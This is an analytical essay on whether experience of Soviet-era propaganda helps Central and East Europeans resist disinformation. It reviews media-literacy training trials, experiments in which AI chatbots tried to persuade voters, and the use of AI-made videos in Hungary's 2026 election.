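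Distance from Russia can't be the whole explanation. People in Ireland and the Netherlands are among the most likely to see the invasion as a threat to their own country, though neither country is near Russia. Soviet tanks crushed a Hungarian uprising in 1956, but the Kremlin's claims are more widespread in Hungary than in most of the region. A threat unites people only if they recognize it, and whether they do depends partly on politicians and the media, whose influence the threat is supposed to explain.

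Even where fear does unite people, it makes them more skeptical of one kind of claim without making them better judges. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, and Moscow denied responsibility. Polish and NATO officials soon concluded that the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defenses. People who rejected the denial simply because it came from Moscow were wrong in this case.

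Fear of Russia doesn't help people resist domestic falsehoods either. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* reports that disinformation in Poland mostly concerns the government, the Catholic Church and disputes over issues such as gay rights, and that a small group of accounts with suspected links to the Law and Justice party has produced much of the disinformation online. Poles may be the hardest people in Europe to convince that Ukraine started the war, but we can infer little from that about how they judge a false story about a Polish politician.

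The unity may not last, either. *The Politicisation of Central European States’ Foreign Policies Towards Ukraine*, a paper from the French defense ministry's research institute, IRSEM, disputes the idea that history and geography determine how these countries treat Russia and Ukraine. It finds that politicians in Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia and Poland increasingly use the war against their domestic rivals, helped by war fatigue and strained public finances. Once aid to Ukraine becomes a party issue, voters have a partisan reason to believe or disbelieve news about the war, even in a country with good reason to fear Russia.

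## Can training build discernment without adding distrust?

Training can probably build discernment without adding distrust, but few trials in the region have tested this properly. In the best one, Hungarian students who wrote to an older relative about spotting fake news believed fewer false political headlines a month later, but no fewer true ones. Other programs taught people to recognize manipulation but did not test whether they had also begun to see it in honest reporting.

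There is reason to hope that training works where exposure did not, because a teacher can immediately tell students which stories are false. People who read party newspapers for forty years seldom found out.

### Learn to Discern in Ukraine

Between October 2015 and March 2016, IREX, an international development nonprofit, ran a course called Learn to Discern for more than 15,000 Ukrainians. IREX trained 361 people to teach the course to colleagues and neighbors, on the theory that people learn more easily from someone they trust. Most participants remembered getting about half a day of lessons on who owns the media, how to check a claim, and how to recognize emotional manipulation.

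A year and a half later, *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) compared 207 of these people with 205 untrained Ukrainians of similar age, sex, education and region. Everyone analyzed two news stories, an accurate report of a shooting at the Russian border and a false one about school reforms that would remove minority languages such as Russian.

The trained group scored 13 percent higher on the false story in relative terms, for example 56.5 points out of 100 if the untrained group averaged 50. It did slightly worse on the true story, though that difference could be due to chance. A stricter cutoff for believing any story would produce this pattern, but so might a real skill that happened not to help with the true story. One story of each kind is too few to tell which explanation is right.

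There was a similar split by education, with university-educated people doing better on the false story and worse on the true one. Murrock and colleagues suggest this may be because critical thinkers are also more skeptical. They note that the course spent more time taking apart manipulative stories than teaching the signs of good reporting, and they recommend that future programs teach both. Still, the training doesn't seem to have made people distrust everything. Among those who followed the news, 55 percent of the trained group trusted at least one source, compared with 50 percent of the others.

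People were not randomly assigned to the course, and those who accepted a colleague's invitation may already have been more careful readers. In New America's *A New Program Has Helped Bring Better Media Literacy to Ukraine*, the media literacy researcher Renee Hobbs also points out that IREX evaluated its own program and did not ask about politics. That omission matters because even an untrained Ukrainian might reject a story about the suppression of the Russian language if they were hostile to Moscow.

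IREX later tried the lessons in 50 Ukrainian schools, where teachers worked them into subjects such as history and art. IREX's *Evaluation of Students' Ability to Detect Misinformation* found that students got better at identifying facts as well as misinformation. This result is more encouraging, but IREX was again evaluating its own work.

### Prebunking videos

Half a day of teaching is expensive, so Google's Jigsaw unit tried advertisements instead. In autumn 2022 it showed six short prebunking videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia about two false claims: that Ukrainian refugees were violent and that they were to blame for the rising cost of living. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, such videos warn people that someone may try to manipulate them, show a small sample of the false claim, and then refute it.

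Klepper (2023) reports in *Google’s now will be ‘prebunking’ online misinformation* that Google's videos drew 38 million views. People who had watched them were better at identifying manipulative techniques than people who had not, and less likely to spread false claims. The effect was largest in Poland and almost absent in Slovakia, possibly because Google had dubbed the videos into Slovak instead of making them for a Slovak audience. But Slovaks are also more receptive than Poles to the Kremlin's account of the war, which may explain the difference instead.

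Neither Klepper nor Jigsaw reports an effect size or mentions testing viewers on accurate news, so viewers may simply have become more suspicious of every story about refugees.

Google and Jigsaw tried again in Ukraine in July 2024 with Moonshot, a company that works against online harms. The new videos, narrated by local influencers, used Ukrainian humor and explained emotional manipulation, taking information out of context, and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports that viewers' ability to recognize a technique in a manipulative headline improved by 8.7 percent on average. The improvement was only 1.5 percent in a 2024 campaign in Poland and four Western European countries.

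If the 8.7 percent figure is in percentage points, about one viewer in eleven learned to spot something they would otherwise have missed. The Ukrainian result might mean that people under constant attack learn faster, but the videos also differed, so the comparison can't show whether they do.

The video about astroturfing had the largest effect, 17.8 percent, which Moonshot attributes partly to giving people a name for something they had already encountered. The astroturfing lesson may also be the most useful one for dealing with AI-generated accounts, because suspecting that repeated messages come from a common source protects people from mass repetition better than general distrust does. But the survey tested whether viewers could recognize the technique in a headline, which is easier than recognizing it in a crowded comment thread.

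### Hungarian students as teachers

*A prosocial fake news intervention with durable effects* (Orosz, Paskuj and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in Hungary that included true headlines. The researchers recruited 801 students at a public university and told them they were helping to build a media course for their parents' and grandparents' generation. Students in the training group read six tips, such as checking the evidence and looking for the same story elsewhere, then explained them in a letter to an older relative. The comparison group wrote a similar letter about embarrassing social media habits, such as sending virtual bouquets.

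The idea was to treat students as experts and give them a reason to care. It also drew on a legacy of communist rule, under which the party banned most independent clubs and associations and many Hungarians withdrew into family life. In 1982, 85 percent of Hungarians said they would not sacrifice themselves for anything except their family, compared with 49 percent of Danes. Orosz and colleagues reasoned that people who would not check the news for society's sake might do it for a relative, such as a grandmother.

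Right after the exercise, the trained students rated false headlines 0.32 standard deviations less accurate than the comparison group did. Four weeks later the gap was 0.22, so the average trained student doubted false headlines more than about 59 percent of the comparison group did. An effect that lasts a month without reminders is unusual. When researchers gave Americans a similar list of tips without the letter, the effect fell from 0.20 to 0.08.

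*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reanalyzed the same trial using only political headlines. After four weeks, the trained students believed false headlines 0.27 standard deviations less than the comparison group did, and believed true ones just as much. If the training had only made them more skeptical, their belief in both should have fallen. The training lowered their belief only in false pro-government headlines, not in true ones, even though about seven in ten of these students preferred the opposition and might have been expected to reject anything that flattered the government.

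This is the strongest evidence from the region that training can build discernment without adding distrust, but it is fragile. The researchers had not registered the political hypotheses in advance, and 28 percent of the students were missing from the follow-up. A conventional test found an effect on the discernment score (p = 0.014), but the paper's Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, favored no effect by about four to one. University students are also easy to teach. The training did not change how willing they were to share false stories, perhaps because they rarely shared news of any kind.

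### When people only become stricter

Some of the best-known training may not have built any skill. In the online game *Bad News*, players pose as fake news producers and win followers by using manipulative techniques. *Go Viral!* does something similar for falsehoods about COVID-19. Both games are based on "inoculation," the theory behind prebunking, and early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

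Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalyzed five of these studies using signal detection theory. They found that the games had not improved discernment when the true and false items were comparable. According to Gehle and colleagues' summary, players had only become more inclined to answer "disinformation."

The original studies often included true headlines, so it may seem odd that researchers missed this. An invented example shows how it can happen:

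| | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed | 90% | 70% |
| False headlines believed | 60% | 30% |
| Difference | 30 points | 40 points |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | 0 |

The player's d′, which measures the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, hardly changed. Belief in false headlines fell by more than belief in true ones because the player started out believing almost everything and then became more skeptical. Raising the cutoff for belief past the middle of the false headlines changed more answers about false headlines than about true ones.

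Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this problem by considering every possible cutoff. If people rate headlines from 1 to 7, a researcher can first count only headlines rated 7 as "believed", then those rated 6 or above, and so on. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which together mark one point on a curve. Being stricter moves a player along the same curve, while being more skilled raises the curve. The 19-country survey about Ukraine used the area under this curve as its discernment score.

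Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with other methods. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, along with alternative versions meant to do less harm. All of them reduced belief in false information, but also in accurate information. Discernment could still have improved if belief in false claims fell more than belief in true ones. But the results show that such messages could make Poles, despite their history, more doubtful of true information.

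Supporters of inoculation responded to the critique by changing the games and pooling more data. Leder and colleagues (2024) added practice headlines to a game and told players whether they had judged each one correctly. This feedback improved discernment, which fits the idea that people need to learn when they are wrong. Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 inoculation experiments, measured discernment and response bias separately, and found better discernment with no general shift toward disbelief. Sander van der Linden, a member of that team, had helped develop the approach and advised Google on its videos, but the pooled data are much broader than the critique's five studies.

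The two sides may be measuring somewhat different skills. In many inoculation experiments, participants try to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is close to what the training teaches. But tone is not a reliable guide to accuracy. A Ukrainian who has learned to distrust emotional language might doubt an accurate report about a missile strike on a hospital, then believe a calm forgery about the national budget. Inoculation probably helps people recognize manipulation techniques, but it is less certain that this makes them better at judging whether news is true.

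### Did Ukrainians become better judges during the war?

If training and hard experience both help, Ukrainians should have improved since 2022. The Media Literacy Index of Ukrainians seems to show that they did. This is a survey by Detector Media, unrelated to the European ranking of similar name. Detector Media's full report gives these results:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
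| Average score | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Above average or high | 51% | 55% | 81% | 76% | 72% | 69% |

UNDP's *Ukrainians maintaining high level of media literacy* (2026), the United Nations agency's press release on a survey from its own project, concludes that "resilience to disinformation remains strong." For the survey's index, interviewers ask people how they recognize reliable news, how often they check it, which devices they use, and whether they understand terms such as "bot" and "cookie," but never ask them to judge a news story.

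The survey's questions also changed. In 2022, the year of the jump, it dropped several hard ones about who owns Ukraine's media and which channels are public, and that alone could have raised the average. In 2024 it added questions about AI, which Detector Media says lowered the scores. The war also changed who could take part, since interviewers couldn't work in occupied areas and millions of people had fled abroad.

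Some answers that raise a person's score have little to do with good judgment. The index rose partly with the number of news sources people used and the time they spent on them. In Ukraine, 71 percent of people now get political news from channels on messaging apps, and 47 percent at least partly trust anonymous channels on apps such as Telegram. In the 19-country survey, Gehle and colleagues found that people who relied more on messaging apps for news were worse at telling true from false, while newspaper readers were better.

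Detector Media also treats it as progress that 37 percent of people now look for a photo or video to confirm a story, up from 22 percent in 2021. That made sense when videos were hard to fake, but AI has made it a much less reliable check. Only 29 percent of internet users say they can almost always recognize an AI-made photo or video, and the survey doesn't test whether they are right. Ukrainians may well have become better judges during the war, but we can't tell from this index.

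### What a good trial would include

A better trial would assign people at random and give the comparison group an equally engaging task, as the Hungarian researchers did. It would use many true and false headlines, roughly matched for difficulty and emotion, so that people could not score well by rejecting everything alarming. Researchers would report d′ and c separately for news that favors each political side.

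They would also test people again after several months, with new headlines, and watch what they share or act on. This takes a large sample. Orosz and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 787 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only 577 remained at their follow-up. To detect an effect of that size separately among government and opposition voters, a trial would need about 1,570 people at the end, so it would have to recruit nearly 2,200 if 28 percent dropped out.

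The test should include both accurate and inaccurate items from AI and human writers, because AI-written material isn't always false. If every AI-written item were false and every human-written one were true, people could get a perfect score by learning to spot the style. The test should also include claims repeated by many accounts, some drawing on independent witnesses and others on a single hidden source, to find out whether training helps people notice the difference.

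## How persuasive is AI, and did Polish voters resist it better than others?

A few minutes with a chatbot can change voters' preferences more than political advertising usually does, and Polish voters showed no sign of resisting better than others. In a 2025 experiment, their preferences shifted about as much as those of Canadians, whose country was never communist, and much more than Americans' preferences had the year before. But the elections differed in ways that could hide some Polish resistance, and nobody has compared Poles who had more experience of propaganda with Poles who had less.

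### One experiment in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran nearly the same experiment before three national elections. The Americans took part in late summer 2024, when Kamala Harris was running against Donald Trump. The Canadians took part in the week before their April 2025 election, in which Mark Carney led the Liberals and Pierre Poilievre the Conservatives. The Poles took part in the two weeks before the first round of their presidential election on May 18, 2025. The main candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, and Karol Nawrocki, a conservative historian backed by the Law and Justice party.

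Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. The chatbot received these answers and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the same questions again.

The most reliable measure is the difference in ratings between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and those who talked with the other's. People's answers drift a little when they rate the same thing twice, but random assignment should make this drift the same in both groups.

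| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Gap in intended vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | 3.1 points | 8.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Gap in intended vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki | 2.2 points | 9.8 points | 6.3 points |

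The Canadian and Polish gaps are based on the 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland who talked to the standard version of the chatbot. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5 points toward the candidate it promoted, and these two shifts add up to the 10-point gap.

The American figure is low partly because half the Americans discussed a candidate's character instead of a policy, and the chatbots were less persuasive on character. Among the Americans who discussed policy, as everyone in Canada and Poland did, the gap was about 3.8 points. The Polish effect was about two and a half times as large.

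Lin and colleagues also asked Poles how they would vote if Trzaskowski and Nawrocki met in a runoff, as they did on June 1. The gaps were larger, at 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. Nawrocki won the real runoff by less than two points. The experiment can't have affected that result much, because it was small and the researchers told participants afterward what the chatbot had been trying to do.

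### Which voters moved

The chatbots moved people who initially opposed their candidate more than people who already supported that candidate. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Poland and Canada, about 10 percent of those who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate said afterward that they would, according to the researchers' replies to their referees, which Nature published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

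The 10 percent figure probably overstates the effect a little. It compares people's answers before and after the conversation, and support among people who start as non-supporters can only go up. Some would have changed their answer even after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Among committed supporters the bias runs the other way, because someone who already rates a candidate at 100 can't go higher. So these figures don't show that opponents are easier to persuade, only that they are far from immune.

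The Polish chatbots had less effect on whether people would vote at all. The pro-Trzaskowski chatbot made his supporters about 4 points more likely to say they would turn out, but the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no clear effect on whether Nawrocki's supporters said they would.

### Why facts mattered

Lin and colleagues tested four versions of the chatbot in Poland, each with its own group of about 500 people:

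| Version of the Polish chatbot | Gap in candidate preference |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 9.9 |
| No tailoring to the individual | 8.4 |
| No advice on how to persuade | 8.1 |
| No facts or evidence | 2.2 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less persuasive. Removing facts cut the effect by 78 percent in Poland and by 59 percent in Canada, where the gap fell to about 4 points. The chatbots used stories and metaphors instead. One compared Carney to a ship's captain in rough waters and then to a skilled gardener.

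The instructions for this version banned facts, but they also told the chatbot not to use rationality, critical thinking or counterevidence. One referee complained in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that this amounted to lobotomizing it. The result therefore shows that people responded much more to an argument with evidence in it than to warm generalities, but it doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning that connected them.

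A chatbot that gave generic reasons was about as persuasive as one that addressed the voter's own concerns, although the groups were too small to rule out an advantage of up to 6 points for tailoring. The third version required no special skill from its operator, because it was told only to make the case for a candidate and chose its own approach. With one voter who cared about immigration, it argued that the far-right candidate Grzegorz Braun might say similar things but that only Nawrocki had the backing to act on them. It also reminded the voter that they had put their own chance of voting at 89 out of 100.

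This suggests that a propagandist wouldn't need personal data or expertise. A generic chatbot with a good supply of facts would achieve most of the persuasive effect, and it could have the same conversation with a million people.

### Were the facts true?

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, though the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates were less accurate in all three countries. Lin and colleagues had another AI system, which could search the web, score each message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot averaged about 82 and the pro-Nawrocki chatbot about 75. The gap was about 2 points in Canada and more than 20 in the United States.

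These scores are imprecise. Lin and colleagues checked the AI scorer against three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Its ratings correlated more strongly with the fact-checkers' average (0.79) than the fact-checkers' ratings did with one another (0.62). But this check used English-language material, so the Polish scores depend on the assumption that the scorer judges Polish politics equally well. The scorer also marked messages down for being one-sided, not just for factual errors. It gave zero to one paragraph praising Trump's integrity, largely because it considered the paragraph biased.

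Inaccuracy didn't make the chatbots more persuasive. The two Polish chatbots each moved people 5.2 points toward their candidates, although one was more accurate than the other. The version without facts persuaded hardly anyone, but it scored almost as high for accuracy as the standard one because it made few claims that could be wrong.

The Poles who changed their minds did not necessarily lack resilience, because resilience includes accepting true claims. A voter who likes Trzaskowski better after learning something accurate about his record in Warsaw has not been fooled.

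But the two groups of Poles began with the same views on average and ended up 10 points apart because they were randomly assigned different chatbots. They can't all have reached the conclusion the full evidence supported. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by leaving out those that favor the other side, and participants evidently did not allow enough for this. To measure discernment, researchers would also have to randomize the accuracy of the claims and see whether false ones moved people less. Lin and colleagues suggest such an experiment as future work.

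### How long the effect lasted

Nobody knows how long the effect lasted in Poland, because Lin and colleagues followed up only with the American participants. Of these, 1,936 answered the questions again an average of 41 days after the conversation. Those whose preference had initially shifted by 10 points were still about 3.4 points from where they had started. If everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 2.5 points.

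That finding is weaker than the immediate effect. People who shifted a lot tended not to shift back, but some of them might have been moving in that direction anyway. The stricter test compares the two randomly assigned groups a month later. By then, the gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero. A 3-point gap remained in the intended vote for Harris, but there was none in the intended vote for Trump.

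If a third of the effect also survived in Poland, about 3 of the 10 points would have remained by late June. This is only a guess. Opinions of a less familiar politician may be easier to change and quicker to change back.

### What the comparison shows about Poles

The chatbots moved Poles and Canadians about equally. If life under propaganda had left Poles with a strong general resistance to persuasion, the chatbots should have moved them less. With groups of this size, the true effect could still be about 4 points smaller or larger in Poland than in Canada, so Poles could be modestly more resistant, but a large difference is unlikely.

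The effect was also large in Canada, which has no communist past, so the larger effect in Poland than in the United States need not mean that Poles are unusually easy to persuade.

Familiarity with the candidates is the most likely reason. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so three more rounds of argument could tell them little. Nawrocki had never held elected office, and Carney had entered politics only that winter. NTV's large effect on the 1999 Russian vote also involved a party that few voters knew well. Lin and colleagues found further support in Massachusetts, in conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, those who talked with the "yes" chatbot and those who talked with the "no" chatbot ended up 23 points apart. So when a subject is new to them, Americans can be moved twice as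 far as Poles were.

Lin and colleagues mention two other possible reasons. The United States has a two-party contest, which may leave fewer people undecided. The American chatbots also had a confusing task, because they had to both win over the other side's supporters and discourage them from voting. In Canada and Poland, the researchers dropped the goal of discouraging voting.

The countries differed in so many ways that the results could hide some Polish resistance. Average trust in AI was 58 out of 100 among participants in Poland, 54 in the United States and 42 in Canada, and people who trusted AI more tended to shift their views more. Canadians shifted as much as Poles despite trusting AI much less. Poles with equally low trust might have shifted less than Canadians, but people in the two countries may also use the trust scale differently.

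The high Polish score doesn't fit the generalized-distrust hypothesis well. These Poles seem to have given a new kind of source the benefit of the doubt, whatever they thought of newspapers and politicians. But they were volunteers from an online survey, and people who sign up to chat with an AI system probably trust it more than people who don't.

### Did older Poles resist more?

One result from the experiment hints at resistance. In an exploratory analysis of the Polish data, age was the best predictor of how much people's views shifted, and older Poles' views shifted less. A Pole who was 60 in 2025 was 24 when communist rule ended, so we would expect this pattern if experience of propaganda had taught people to be careful.

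We would also expect this if older people in any country have firmer political views or less patience with chatbots. As with the headline tests, we could tell by comparing the effect of age in Poland with its effect in Canada, which was never communist. Lin and colleagues have made the quantitative data public, so anyone could try this without a new experiment.

Even then, age would be a crude substitute for experience. The researchers did not ask whether participants had read underground newspapers, had relatives in prison or had belonged to the party. Two people born in Gdańsk in 1960 could have had very different experiences of propaganda. If older Poles were harder to persuade, they might be better at judging arguments or just more reluctant to believe anything. Nobody checked whether they resisted weak arguments more than strong ones, which would help distinguish these explanations.

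### How far the result applies outside the experiment

People are usually warier when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so it matters what the participants knew. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they were aware the AI would try to change their minds, but the researchers say they told the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They used a similar procedure in Canada and Poland. Participants could presumably tell within a message or two that the chatbot had a favorite. But the Russians in Alyukov's focus groups, who looked for loaded words and dramatic music, would have found little to suspect in a polite message full of facts from a supposedly neutral source.

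Participants also gave the chatbots their full attention, which a campaign can't count on. In an ordinary election, people would have to choose to talk to a chatbot, and those who opposed its candidate would be the least likely to do so. Voters would also hear from the other side. If both candidates had equally good chatbots with equal reach, much of the effect would presumably cancel out.

Poland is also only one country, and neither chatbot argued for anything like the Kremlin's account of the war. An AI system that did might fail to persuade most Poles but persuade many Bulgarians, since broadcast propaganda has mostly persuaded people who were already inclined to agree with it.

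### What makes AI more persuasive

Larger experiments elsewhere suggest that AI can be more persuasive than it was in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect more, by up to half.

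Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that AI using every technique combined could move opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The corresponding figure for each Polish chatbot is about 5 points, although people may hold firmer views about a presidential race than about most of the 707 issues in the Hackenburg study.

The most persuasive models included the most information, as the Polish and Canadian results suggested they would. They also made the most errors. This can be consistent with the finding that inaccurate chatbots were no more persuasive, because a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of real ones, and listeners who can't tell the difference are impressed by the quantity. This kind of propaganda is difficult for people who learned to be suspicious of slogans, because it looks like the evidence they were taught to ask for.

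According to Vargiu and Nai, political advertising usually shifts less than one percentage point of the vote. A human canvasser making the same case would be a fairer comparison for a chatbot, because an advertisement can't answer questions and few people give one several minutes of attention. The chatbots' success probably doesn't depend on people trusting machines more than humans. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* cites experiments in which people changed their minds to a similar extent whether they were told the arguments came from an AI system or a person. If that holds for elections, a chatbot posing as an ordinary voter might be about as persuasive as one that disclosed it was an AI.

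Lin and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. They did not want to influence real elections, so they explained the experiment to participants before the vote and did not check how anyone voted. Some Poles may have said in the survey that they had changed their minds, then voted as they had originally intended.

Even so, the Polish result is evidence against the idea that reading between the lines will protect people from AI. That habit helped readers find what a newspaper was hiding, but the Polish chatbots argued for their candidate throughout the conversation. Noticing which facts the chatbots left out would have helped voters more, but they could do that only if they already knew the other side's case.

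## What happened when AI-made content flooded elections in the region?

Before Hungary's election of April 12, 2026, the governing party, Fidesz, and its allies released AI-made videos on a scale no other EU country had seen from its own government. Fidesz lost by a wide margin, but that is weak evidence that Hungarians were resilient. Many of them had believed similar claims in 2022, Fidesz was in trouble before most of the videos appeared, and most of its supporters still believed its main claim about the war. In Romania and Moldova, paid networks seem to have mattered more than AI.

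### What Fidesz and its allies made

Fidesz had governed since 2010 under Viktor Orbán. Its challenger was Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter. Fidesz's main message was that Magyar would take orders from Brussels and Kyiv and drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

In the campaign's most notorious video, which lasts 33 seconds, a young girl waits for her father to come home from the war while his captors execute him. Fidesz's Budapest branch posted it on February 18, and the national party followed a day later. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, a study for the Budapest research institute Political Capital, counted how often people had played this and other AI videos:

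| Video | Posted | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon about Tisza's alleged domestic plans | October 2025 | 28 million |
| "Tisza Santa Claus" brings a family harmful gifts | December 2025 | 17 million |
| Magyar and a retired general drag a young man off to the army | October 2025 | 10 million |
| Magyar mutters in a straitjacket | October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, phones Magyar with orders | February 2026 | 5.5 million |
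| The soldier's execution | February 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Magyar appears to announce pension cuts | October 2025 | 0.5 million |

Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters, so these figures include many repeat plays. Advertisements for the Santa video, which was played 17 million times, reached at least 1.9 million people.

The video most likely to deceive viewers had the smallest audience in the table. It was a realistic clip, posted by Orbán's campaign director, of Magyar making statements about pensions that he had never made. Most of the other videos looked artificial. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a briefing from a European network of fact-checkers, explains that the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz didn't check the execution or telephone videos because viewers could easily tell that they were AI-made. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* reports that Orbán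 told his followers the telephone call was AI-generated, then warned that it "could become reality" after the election.

These videos were meant to frighten people more than to fool them, and viewers can be frightened by a video they know is fake. Demény and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes still influenced people who had been warned about them. A test of whether people can tell true headlines from false ones would not measure this effect.

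Some of the AI content was text. Desmarais (2026), in *‘Fabricating proof’*, reports that Orbán's party forged a Tisza program and leaked it to the news site Index, which published a story about its large tax rises. According to Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, AI had written the document, which included a tax on pets. A tabloid repeating the forged program's promises went to every household despite a court ruling. AI made the forgery easier to write, but delivering it to the whole country still required money and printing.

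The opposition used AI too, on a smaller scale. A website linked to the Democratic Coalition, a small opposition party, posted six realistic videos in which invented Hungarians living abroad said they would vote for Orbán and then laughed mockingly.

### Spreading videos after the advertising halt

Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 because they did not want to comply with new transparency rules. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political advertising on the two companies' platforms, 87 percent of all such spending in Hungary, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026).

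Pro-government advertisers found ways around the halt. They reposted advertisements as soon as Meta removed them, disguised political messages as cartoons, and opened new Facebook pages just to advertise. One such page, "Not Our War," had a few hundred followers but ran 380 advertisements. The National Resistance Movement, a campaign group close to Fidesz that made most of the videos in the table, spent at least €62,000 in the first month after the halt. That is about 6 percent of what Fidesz and all its allies had been spending in an average month.

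Fidesz also tried to reach voters without advertising. It organized about 60,000 supporters into a private Facebook group called Fight Club and told them which posts to like and share. Journalists at the news site Telex also found some 2,000 fake profiles and pages promoting Fidesz politicians. Neither the group nor the fake profiles and pages worked very well. In the last week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted two and a half times as often as Tisza's but received 3.5 million fewer reactions.

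AI made videos cheap to produce, but it could not make people share them. Fidesz's most-viewed AI videos got much of their audience from paid advertising. Facebook reactions measure enthusiasm rather than persuasion, though, and a frightened pensioner might watch a video to the end without clicking on anything.

### What people said about the AI videos

On March 23–26, the polling company Medián telephoned 1,000 adults for Political Capital. Of these, 73 percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made or manipulated. Among those who had, 52 percent had at times been unsure whether a video was real. Some 37 percent had believed a video and later learned it was fake.

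As with the Eurobarometer's question about disinformation, people can't report a fake they still believe, so more people were probably fooled than said so. Tisza supporters were more likely than Fidesz supporters to say they had seen AI videos (88 percent against 53 percent). Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them or recognized fewer, and these explanations have opposite implications for how well the videos worked.

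Sixty-three percent of respondents said they could recognize such videos, but only 14 percent thought the average user could. If the 63 percent were right about themselves, the average user could too.

Nine in ten people called the use of AI-made or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues consider this a key reason the videos had only partial success. But people who disapprove of such videos can still be influenced by them. In an earlier survey, reported in Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians* (2025), 69 percent of Fidesz voters supported the party even though they agreed that deceiving people with fake videos is election fraud.

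### Did Hungarians see through the propaganda?

Baltic News' *Study* claimed that Hungarians had "debunked" Orbán's propaganda faster than it could spread. The claim rests on an analysis by the company Repsense of about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments. Repsense cautions that Facebook overrepresents committed partisans and that its findings are not an opinion poll.

Medián's telephone survey is better evidence. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports that 62 percent of people rejected the claim that Ukraine, with help from the EU and NATO, was trying to draw Hungary into the war. Undecided voters rejected it by 53 percent to 23. But 78 percent of Fidesz supporters accepted it, and 67 percent were certain it was true. Fidesz won 36.3 percent of the domestic party-list vote. If its voters accepted the claim at the same rate as the supporters surveyed,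 Fidesz voters who accepted it would make up about 28 percent of all domestic list voters.

The 62 percent figure also can't show whether people could tell true claims from false ones, because the survey tested no true claims and no false ones that favored Tisza. Lakmusz found, for example, that Tisza had misread official statistics and wrongly claimed in its program that the prices of some products had risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010. If most Tisza voters believed that, they may have rejected the war claim more because of their politics than because they could spot false claims.

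The 2022 election is stronger evidence against the idea that Hungarians are resilient. Péter Krekó, director of Political Capital, told Teczár (2026) in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* that more than half of voters that year had believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. Largely the same people voted in 2026, with the same experience of communist propaganda. If that experience had given them a skill or a lasting habit of disbelief, it should have helped in 2022 too. The two surveys asked different questions, and the war was only weeks old at the time of the earlier vote, but a change this large in four years points to circumstances rather than a legacy of communism.

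*Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (Fülöp and Teczár, 2026) suggests that former Fidesz voters might still believe the party's falsehoods about Ukraine but care more about the state of the hospitals. This would explain why the Kremlin's claims remain more widespread in Hungary than in most of the region.

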